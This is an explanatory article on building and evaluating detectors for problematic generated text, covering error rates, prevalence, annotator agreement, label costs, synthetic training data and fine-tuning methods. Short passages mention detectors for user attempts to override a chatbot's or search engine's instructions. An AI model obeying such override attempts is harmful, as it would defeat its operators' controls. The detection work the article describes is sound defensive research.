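# Detecting Problematic Content in Generated Text: Fine-Tuned, Topic-Based and Prompt-Based Classifiers Compared

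## The task: deciding which generated texts to flag

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft web pages and write exam questions, and the models produce text much faster than staff can read it. Many operators therefore run a second program to find output that is hateful, dangerous, biased or otherwise unfit to publish. A detector is any system that reads a text and decides whether to flag it as problematic. Much of the technology is older than the chatbots it now screens, because researchers built many of the early detectors for social media posts.

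A detector applies a policy, the written rules that define what counts as problematic in a given setting. *LPG* (2026), a paper on detectors that take the policy as part of their input, defines the input as a text x and a policy P = {p₁, …, p_K} of K rules. The output is a verdict of safe or unsafe and, for an unsafe text, the numbers of the rules it breaks. Many detectors instead return only a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a downloadable model that OpenAI trained for this task, lists output formats ranging from a single 0 or 1 to a record with the broken rule, a confidence level and a short reason.

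According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers decide how, if at all, to use the model's conclusions. An operator may block flagged text, send it back for revision, show it to fewer people or queue it for a human reviewer. The choice affects how many wrong flags the operator can tolerate, since a reviewer can clear a queued answer in a minute, but a user loses some help when an answer is wrongly blocked.

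Some text, such as threats, abuse of an ethnic group and instructions for making drugs, is objectionable almost anywhere. Ready-made detectors concentrate on these obvious cases. In *Bielik Guard*, for instance, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a Polish detector on five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

Other text is a problem only in certain settings. In *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*, Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024) studied material that the language model GPT-4 had written for a standardised test of English. Their example of an unfair item asks whether the listener went to one of The Eras Tour shows, and the correct reply mentions loving Taylor Swift. The item is inoffensive, but a candidate who has never heard of the tour could get it wrong despite knowing English well. The fair version asks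 about a music concert. Another item mentions a man in hospital with a bad case of Covid-19. That is ordinary news between friends, but in a test it could upset a candidate enough to distort the result.

A detector of hate and threats would not flag either item, which would be correct under its own policy. To apply the test publisher's policy, a detector has to be given that policy, and the main kinds of detector differ in how this is done.

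### Three kinds of detector

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a model already trained on a large body of general text. Developers then train it further, on examples people have labelled problematic or acceptable, to output a label or score. OpenAI points out that such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer the rules from what the labelled examples have in common.

A topic-based classifier assigns a text to a topic and flags it if that topic is on a restricted list. A person sets the policy by drawing up the list. For an English test, the list might include serious illness.

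In prompt-based classification, someone gives a general language model the policy and the text and asks whether the text breaks the policy. The model isn't retrained, so a new policy takes effect as soon as someone rewrites the instructions. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, combine this approach with fine-tuning. They are language models that developers have trained specifically to judge whether prompts or responses are safe.

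### Tokens, embeddings and two kinds of model

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The smaller Bielik Guard model has a vocabulary of 50,001 tokens. Running a model takes longer and costs more as the number of tokens in the text grows.

The model then turns the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A complaint about a late train and a complaint about a cancelled flight should have nearby embeddings even if they share hardly any words, and both should be far from the embedding of a recipe.

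An encoder, such as Google's BERT, turns text into vectors and does not generate text. The vector for each token reflects the words both before and after it. To make a classifier, developers add a small final layer to the encoder. In the smaller Bielik Guard model, this layer converts 768 numbers into five raw scores, one for each category. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then converts each raw score s to a value between 0 and 1.

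A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text from left to right, one token at a time, so when it is used as a detector it has to write out its verdict. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) object in *GLiGuard* that this turns a classification problem into text generation. Their encoder has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the guard models they compared it with have 7 to 27 billion. The larger generative models are more flexible because they can follow instructions in ordinary language, whereas a conventional encoder classifier has a fixed set of outputs and needs retraining when the categories change. GLiGuard is a partial exception, since it takes the names of its tasks and labels as part of the input.

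### Counting the errors

Suppose an operator screens 10,000 generated texts, 1% of which are problematic. The detector catches 90% of the problematic texts and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. Each text then falls into one of four groups.

| | Problematic | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (correct flags) | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 9,405 (correct passes) | 9,415 |
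| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of all texts that are truly problematic: 100 / 10,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of truly problematic texts that the detector flags: 90 / 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags: 495 / 9,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly problematic: 90 / 585, or about 15%.
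- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to about 0.26.

Even with a false positive rate of only 5%, more than five flags in six are wrong, because that rate applies to 9,900 unproblematic texts, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 100 problematic ones. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this problem. This detector is right about 95% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

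Most detectors give each text a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which texts are flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more problematic texts. If a stricter setting in the example cut recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 1%, it would flag 70 texts correctly and 99 wrongly. Precision would rise to 41%, but 20 more problematic texts would get through.

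The first version of Bielik Guard was too quick to flag anything that touched on crime, and Wróbel and colleagues released a second version that differed only in its threshold calibration. On 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, the smaller model's precision rose from 67% to 78%, as false alarms fell from 36 to 19 and correct flags from 74 to 66. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, recall fell from 70% to 56%. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much harm a missed text does. Wróbel and colleagues thought it was, arguing that users who see too many false alarms may switch the safety feature off.

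The choice of threshold matters more for some detectors than for others. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, plotted F1 against the threshold for a range of hate-speech detectors. For Detoxify and TweetHate, two openly available classifiers, F1 plateaued, so the exact setting hardly mattered. F1 had a more definite peak for Google's Perspective service and OpenAI's moderation service. For BERT-HateXplain, another open classifier, it dropped sharply outside a narrow range of thresholds. A threshold can also stop working when the texts change. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested their Polish classifier on an unfamiliar style of prompt. It still ranked texts well, but it gave the problematic ones much lower scores than before, so the old threshold missed many of them.

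Prevalence does even more damage to comparisons. With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On a balanced test set of 10,000 texts, half problematic and half acceptable, the detector from the example makes 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones. Precision is now 95% and F1 is 0.92, though the detector and threshold are the same. Balancing a test set is reasonable because a random sample might contain too few violations to measure recall. Stowe and colleagues balanced their test questions. But precision on a balanced set doesn't predict what share of the flagged texts reviewers will find problematic in practice, and F1 scores from test sets with different prevalence are not comparable. In a benchmark used by Górski and colleagues, 97% of the texts concerned crime, and a program that answered "crime" to every input scored an F1 of 0.91, pooled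 over all categories.

The effect appears in real traffic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Rarity explains only part of this drop. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, so real traffic also contains many near misses that a curated test set may not include.

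Prevalence itself is hard to pin down. The definition above counts texts, but a platform may care more about what people actually see. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who work at Pinterest, count the share of views that went to violating content. They also give a standard correction for an imperfect detector:

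true prevalence = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

In the worked example, the detector flags 5.85% of texts, almost six times the true rate of 1%. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%. When violations are rare, however, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the result substantially. An operator who believed the false positive rate was 4% instead of 5% would estimate a prevalence of 2.2%.

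### How generated text differs from human posts

People on social media mostly state their views, while people talking to a chatbot ask questions and give instructions, and a request for something vile can be polite. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well toxicity detectors work on chatbot messages. It collected 10,166 user messages from a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and labelled 7.1% of them toxic. OpenAI's moderation service at the time caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective caught 2.7%. HateBERT, an existing version of BERT further trained on abusive language, caught 77%, but only 6% of the messages it flagged were toxic. An encoder trained on a combination of older toxicity datasets reached an F1 of 0.43 on the chatbot messages, and the same encoder reached 0.72 when trained on ToxicChat's own examples.

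Part of that failure came from the recommended cut-off of 0.7, which was far too high for this material. Perspective's scores were still informative. In a trial, Lin and colleagues could discard every message below a very low score and lose only one toxic message in 48.

ToxicChat's labels, though, describe what users typed, while a detector for generated text has to judge the reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and labelled the 41,944 usable prompt–response pairs. About 53% of the prompts carried a malicious label, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the prompt and response labels agreed on barely half the pairs. This gap arose mostly because the models gave safe replies, but also because many of the "malicious" prompts tried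 to override a chatbot's instructions without asking for anything harmful. A detector that blocks on the prompt alone will therefore throw away many acceptable answers.

Real chat logs support the same conclusion. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from several chatbots, toxicity rates are generally higher for user messages than for model replies. These rates are based on flags from two detectors, not human judgements, and the detectors' results differed substantially.

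Detectors built on human posts handle generated text better than the chatbot results would suggest. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, had six language models write about 34 identity groups, labelled the 7,838 usable texts by hand and ran eight hate-speech detectors on them. Most of the detectors scored higher on the generated texts than on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Perspective, for example, had an F1 of 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.68 on the human posts. Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that detectors did worse on human writing. However, the generated samples came from a few simple prompts and the human posts were more varied, so the comparison probably overstates how well the detectors work on generated text.

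The advantage also depended on which model wrote the text. On text from GPT-4, Perspective's F1 fell to 0.62. Shen and colleagues attributed this partly to profanity, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful samples and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Detectors misclassified enthusiastic swearing as hate. Both models are now several generations old, but newer models still differ in how much hateful text they produce. When Becker and colleagues gave the same kinds of prompts to more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano produced no hateful text in 1,836 attempts, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced it 1,253 times. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore change both the prevalence and the style of the problematic text, and a precision figure measured on the old model's output will not apply to the new model's.

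## Labels: who decides, how well they agree and how many are needed

Labels are people's decisions about which texts in a sample are problematic. Fine-tuned classifiers learn from labels, while prompt-based and topic-based detectors need few or none for training. All three need labels for evaluation, because precision and recall are calculated by comparing a detector's output with human decisions, on texts that were not used to build it.

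### From a written policy to a test set

Labelling starts with a policy, which has to cover awkward cases in advance. The guidelines for *EduGuardBench* (2025), a test of chatbots that play a teacher, count a response as harmful if it gives specific, usable help with a harmful request, even if it opens with a refusal. The expert annotators trained on these guidelines and went back to them in meetings to settle disagreements.

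How the question is asked also affects agreement. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, needed labels for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a first pilot they asked for one overall judgement, and agreement was poor, at 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale, and they could see that most of the remaining disagreement was about the second question.

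Annotators also need practice and checking. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), a data company supplied a core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations and sent back work with too many errors. Hakimi and colleagues kept six of the eight recruits who took a 50-comment qualification test.

Usually two or more people label the same text independently. When they disagree, the project can take a majority vote, ask another person to decide, or have the annotators discuss it. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which deals with requests that combine images and text, two annotators agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. Adjudicators reviewed the 4,032 disagreements. To catch mistakes that both annotators made, they also reviewed 932 cases where the annotators agreed but a model's assessment differed.

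Finally, developers set some labelled texts aside for testing. Hakimi and colleagues had three or six people label each of 1,200 test comments, but only one person label each of 3,800 training comments. This is a sensible use of money because a classifier can average out some random errors in its training labels, while an error in a test label directly affects the score.

A test set also needs enough problematic texts. If a detector's true recall is r and the test set contains n problematic texts, the standard error of the measured recall is √(r(1 − r)/n). With a recall of 90% and 100 problematic texts, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the measured recall will usually fall between 84% and 96%. In the earlier example, finding those 100 would mean labelling all 10,000 texts.

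### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which two annotators give the same label. Like accuracy, it looks high when most texts are acceptable, even if the two rarely flag the same ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of texts on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged texts at random at their own overall rate.

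Suppose two annotators read 100 texts. They both flag 15, each flags 5 more alone, and neither flags the other 75. Observed agreement is (15 + 75) / 100, or 0.90. Each annotator flags 20% of the texts, so by chance they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of them and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That makes pₑ = 0.68, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

A common convention treats kappa values above 0.8 as very good and values above 0.4 as acceptable. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and kappa depends heavily on how rare flags are. If the two annotators had flagged only 2 texts in common, each had flagged 5 others alone, and neither had flagged the remaining 88, they would still agree on 90% of the texts, but kappa would be 0.23.

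The same effect occurs in real labelling projects. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators judged chatbot responses to several kinds of attack. They were unanimous on 92% of one set of 100 responses and 90% of another, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.53 for the first set and 0.86 for the second. Nearly all the responses in the first set probably deserved the same label, so most of the agreement could be expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also handles missing labels, can be interpreted in much the same way.

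### Why annotators disagree

A low kappa can have several causes that need different remedies. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish misunderstood tasks, ambiguous policies and differing values. They had 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels to see which features of a conversation led that person to flag it.

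The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Some flagged conversations because the user had been offensive, a mistake that clearer instructions could fix. Others flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing. The policy was unclear about those, so its writers needed to decide how to label them. In one case, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Annotators with a college education tended to call this unsafe, and those with less schooling tended to call it safe. Training cannot settle a difference like that, so someone has to choose whose judgement the detector should follow.

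Some apparent disagreement between annotators comes from slips or from answers that differ but are compatible. The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, at first gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they reviewed their differences, corrected slips and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

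Disputes about hate speech seem to be mostly of this stubborn kind. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disputed posts had votes only for "hateful" and "offensive". Workers had also marked the words that justified their choice, and on these posts most pairs who chose different labels had marked largely the same words, so they had apparently read the post the same way but differed on what counts as hateful.

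### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

When a test label is wrong, a detector that gets the text right loses a mark. If a detector's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the test labels are wrong, then for a yes-or-no label and independent errors

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 90%, one that is really 95% accurate scores 86%, and one that is really 90% accurate scores 82%. The errors lower every score and narrow the gaps between detectors, which makes it harder to tell which is better.

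*ToxiFrench* (2025) applies this reasoning to French comments. Two annotators agreed on about 90% of a sample, and the paper takes this as the upper limit for any toxicity classifier on the dataset. That limit is too strict as a general rule, because a majority label is more reliable than one person's, so a detector can agree with it more closely than the annotators agree with one another. Hakimi and colleagues asked an independent expert to relabel 120 of their test comments. The expert's kappa was 0.73 with the crowd's majority label and 0.65 on average with individual workers, while the workers' average kappa with one another was 0.47.

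The limit is clearest on disputed texts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a version of BERT on HateXplain's majority labels. It matched the label on 80% of the test posts where the workers had been unanimous and 58% of the disputed ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. Training on the split of votes instead of the majority changed almost nothing. Giving the model a separate output for each worker raised accuracy on unanimous posts to 83% but lowered it to 55% on disputed ones. The label on a disputed post often reflects two workers' votes against a third's, so some of this shortfall comes from the labels, and a better classifier would not remove it.

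### A few hundred expert labels or 100,000 from a crowd

How many labels training requires depends on which texts people label and who labels them. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe an experiment at Google Ads on finding advertisements that break policy. Their example of a violation is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of real traffic. Experts who labelled ads at random would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones, so Krause and Chang used a language model to find more useful examples:

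1. The model receives a description of clickbait and labels a large pool of ads, with many mistakes.
2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those the model called clickbait and those it called benign.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confused. The software picks pairs of ads that lie closest together but have different labels. These pairs sit on either side of the decision boundary, the line between what the model flags and what it passes.
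4. Human experts label the pairs. If there are too many, pairs that cover more of the variety among the ads take priority.
5. A random part of the expert labels goes into fine-tuning the model, and the rest measure how well it agrees with the experts. The new model then starts another round.

The rounds end when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

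Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder task with two small Gemini models, of 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, some 95% of them benign. The expert route used 400 to 450 training labels for the easier task and about 250 for the harder one, plus about 250 and 150 for evaluation. All the results are values of Cohen's kappa:

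| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% when trained on a few hundred labels instead of 100,000. The smaller model did not improve, but it reached the same low level with far fewer labels. Every model stopped improving well below the level of agreement among the experts. Krause and Chang report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the kappa between experts is above about 0.8. The larger model still improved on the harder task, where kappa was 0.78, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. They also report that production systems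 with larger models have used up to 10,000 times less data, but they give no scores for those systems.

The expert labels came from better annotators, covered harder examples and included about 40% violations instead of 5%, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed. Hakimi and colleagues tested four methods of picking the most informative comments to label, and none was reliably better than picking at random. But they had already filtered their comments by topic, and about a fifth were hostile. A random sample of advertising traffic would contain almost no violations, so much of the benefit of Google's method may come simply from finding some. The evaluation ads also came from near the decision boundary, so the kappa of 0.56 describes performance on difficult cases and could be quite different on ordinary traffic.

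*Improving hate speech detection with large language models* (Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence about the annotators, since it kept the texts the same and changed only who labelled them. Five groups labelled 494 German-language comments from two Swiss newspapers. Three experts also labelled every comment. They agreed on about 80% at first and discussed the rest until they reached consensus, and their final labels served as the standard. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 or 250 majority labels from each group.

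Without fine-tuning, the model separated harmful from harmless comments with an F1 of 0.79. The F1 scores after fine-tuning follow from the error counts that Umansky and colleagues give in their supplement:

| Source of the labels | Agreement within the group (alpha) | F1, 100 labels | F1, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trained research assistants | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 107 activists | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
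| 53 crowd workers from Prolific | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 24 citizen scientists | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 17 crowd workers from Appen | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The original model improved only when it was trained on 250 labels from the research assistants. They were also the only group whose labels were closer to the experts' than the original model's were. More labels from the activists or the Appen workers made the result worse. The model also reproduced its annotators' tendencies. The activists were cautious about flagging comments, and the model trained on 250 of their labels wrongly flagged 7% of harmless comments but missed 44% of harmful ones.

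The error counts cover all 494 comments, including those used for training, so the scores after fine-tuning may be too high. The figure of 0.79 also came from a different prompt. With the prompt used for fine-tuning, the original model scored only 0.54, and fine-tuning on any group's labels improved on that. A well-chosen prompt had already achieved most of what fine-tuning could, and only the best labels improved on it. With newer models, labels probably have to meet a higher standard.

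The benefit of extra labels can also shrink quickly. *Train After You Measure* (2026) fine-tuned small models to sort one person's email. After about 300 labels, each further 100 improved a 0.8-billion-parameter model by less than one percentage point. The 300-label figure may not apply to judging harm, which is a different task. The test set contained only two spam messages, too few to show whether the model had learned to recognise spam.

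### Synthetic examples

When users rarely break a company's policy, there are few violations to label, but a language model can write examples. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, used this method at JPMorgan Chase for two detectors. One was meant to detect attempts to override the instructions of a search engine for financial reports, and the other to detect off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot. Both screened users' queries, though the method would also work for generated replies.

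In Fence, a generator model receives some real, harmless queries and a written definition of the violation, and writes new queries that fit that definition. A second model, the discriminator, receives one real and one synthetic query, predicts which is synthetic and explains why. A third model uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, so that the next batch is harder to tell from real queries. The loop stops when rewriting no longer helps or after a fixed number of rounds.

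Lakara and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on equal numbers of real harmless queries and synthetic violations: 500 of each for overriding instructions and 250 of each for off-topic questions. They tested it only on real queries that people had labelled. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for acceptable queries:

| Detector | Overriding instructions | Off-topic questions |
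|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained on Fence data | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Gemma trained on synthetic data without the feedback loop | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Gemma without fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The feedback loop clearly helped, but the off-topic result is weaker than it looks. That test contained 154 acceptable queries and 46 violations, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for the Fence model. The Fence model caught some violations but also raised false alarms. Another model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions and nobody refined them by hand, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

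Because every harmless training example was real and every violation was machine-written, a classifier could learn to spot machine-written prose instead of learning the policy. This would be especially damaging in a detector for generated text, where everything it reads is machine-written. Lakara and colleagues saw a similar confusion in their own loop. When they let the discriminator's instructions change as well, the instructions drifted from separating real and synthetic queries towards separating safe and harmful ones, and the researchers had to freeze them.

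A test on synthetic texts can hide such problems. Mohammadi, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Conversations, Real Results*, built a detector for Italian job advertisements that address only one gender. They started from 99 real advertisements, replaced job titles, adjectives and verbs with blanks, and filled the blanks from lists of masculine, feminine and neutral words. A rule then labelled a sentence with *insegnante*, a teacher of either gender, as inclusive and one with *infermiere*, a male nurse, as not inclusive. This produced thousands of labelled texts without anyone having to read each one.

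Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model fine-tuned on synthetic advertisements, was 99% accurate on synthetic test advertisements and 71% accurate on real ones. The training and test sets used different templates, but all the templates followed the same rule, and real advertisements are less regular. The templates were also drawn from the real advertisements used in the test, so the 71% may be optimistic. GPT-4o-mini, given a prompt and a few examples, was 64% accurate on the real advertisements. Phi-3-mini was therefore more accurate overall, but it caught only 58% of the non-inclusive texts, while GPT-4o-mini caught 74% and raised many more false alarms.

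### What labels cost

Recent prices for crowd labels range from a few cents to almost a dollar per text. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for 5,000 short comments. The other prices come from language tasks unrelated to harm. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions in reviews, and *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) with whether "they" refers to one person or several.

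| Who labels | Price per text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, short comments | $0.08 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Crowd workers, three per text | £0.41 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Crowd workers, all responses | $0.41 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Crowd workers, usable responses only | $0.93 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Local students | $0.69 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
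| GPT-5.2, short comments | $0.001 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Model on the researchers' own hardware | at most $0.0025 (estimate) | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.36 (estimate) | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |

A low quoted price can be misleading. In the pronoun study, the researchers had to pay every crowd worker but kept only the reliable ones' answers, which more than doubled the price of a usable label and made local students cheaper. Model prices vary even more. The estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, which allows 10,000 tokens per text, is several hundred times the price of GPT-5.2 on short comments.

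Each expert label costs more than a crowd label, but a project may need far fewer of them. Google used roughly 650 ads for training and evaluation on its easier task. If two specialists each labeled all of them at the pace of the pronoun study, one to two hours per 100 texts, and were each paid $100 an hour, the labels would cost $1,300 to $2,600 in total. At 8 cents each, 100,000 crowd labels would cost about $8,000.

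Labels from a language model are by far the cheapest, spare people from reading abuse, and can be good enough to train a smaller classifier, but they have systematic faults. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, the share of comments about border control that GPT-5.2 flagged was 49 percentage points higher than the share human annotators flagged. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the same chatbot responses about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. Hakimi and colleagues still relied on people for their test labels. If a language model labels the test data too, any mistake it shares with the detector will count as a correct answer.

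## Classifiers fine-tuned on labelled examples

Training a classifier on labelled examples is fairly routine once the labels exist. The harder problems come later, when the policy changes or the classifier is used on texts unlike its training examples.

### From a text to a score

The layer that developers add to an encoder has a table of weights W and a list of offsets b, which convert the text's vector h into one raw score per class. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

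p = softmax(Wh + b), where softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the raw scores are 2 for "problematic" and −1 for "acceptable", softmax gives "problematic" a probability of e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so two classes can't both have a high probability. A detector whose categories can overlap, such as Bielik Guard, therefore converts each score to a probability separately.

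The new layer starts with random weights, so its first outputs are meaningless. Training improves them by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one text is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.05 if that probability is 0.95, and 3.0 if it is 0.05. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and the training program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, with the largest corrections for confident mistakes.

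Donald, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) used typical settings in *Investigating transformer models for textual bias detection*. They cut each text to at most 128 tokens, updated the weights after every 10 texts and went through the training set 10 times. After training, the operator sets a threshold on p.

### Rare classes, calibration and overfitting

When only 1% of the training texts are problematic, a model can achieve a low loss by labelling nearly everything acceptable. A common remedy is to give the rarer class more weight in the loss. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) did this for hate speech. A common weight is N / (2n), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number in the class. In a set of 10,000 texts with 100 problematic ones, each problematic text gets a weight of 50 and each acceptable one about 0.5, so the two classes have equal total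 weight.

Weighting distorts the scores, though. In this example, even an ideal model would overstate the odds that a text is problematic by a factor of 99, the ratio of the two weights. A score of 0.5 would correspond to a true probability of 1%, and a score of 0.9 to about 8%. Training on a balanced sample has the same effect. The operator can still find a good threshold, but only by testing on a set of texts with a realistic share of problematic content.

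A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 are problematic. Zaratiana and colleagues found in early experiments that GLiGuard was overconfident, and added a term to its loss to counteract this. A simpler correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out labelled texts. Dividing the raw scores by 2 would reduce the 0.95 in the example above to 0.82. With two classes, the scaling doesn't change the ranking of the texts.

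A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar texts may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on one hate-speech dataset, had it label texts from another, and then trained it further on the texts it had labelled with at least 85% confidence. They tried this on six pairs of datasets, and in two of them BERT never reached that confidence. In three of the other four, the extra training worsened BERT's performance.

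A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training texts that do not hold elsewhere. The risk is higher with small training sets, because even a small encoder has enough parameters to memorise a few hundred texts. Developers usually monitor the loss on held-out texts and stop training when it begins to rise.

That check fails if the held-out texts share the same peculiarity. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) took harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another. Every harmful prompt ended with a full stop, and hardly any of the harmless ones did. A classifier using only the final punctuation could separate them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training anything.

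### What the variants change

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. This is practical for encoders with a few hundred million parameters, but a model a hundred times larger needs far more memory, and each policy needs its own copy of the model. *xList-Hate* (2026) fully fine-tunes encoders and small language models but uses adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen model, for models of up to 27 billion parameters. A classification layer added to a generative model uses the last token's vector, because only that vector reflects the whole text.

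The most common adapters use low-rank tuning. The original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) used a version of this method that also compresses the frozen weights to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 36 hate-speech datasets.

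Prompt tuning changes even less, leaving the model alone and learning only a few vectors that go in front of the text, where written instructions would normally be. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) used 10 such vectors, or 81,920 trainable numbers, with PaLM, a Google model of 62 billion parameters. They scored each text by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next token. One copy of the model can serve many policies, because only the vectors differ.

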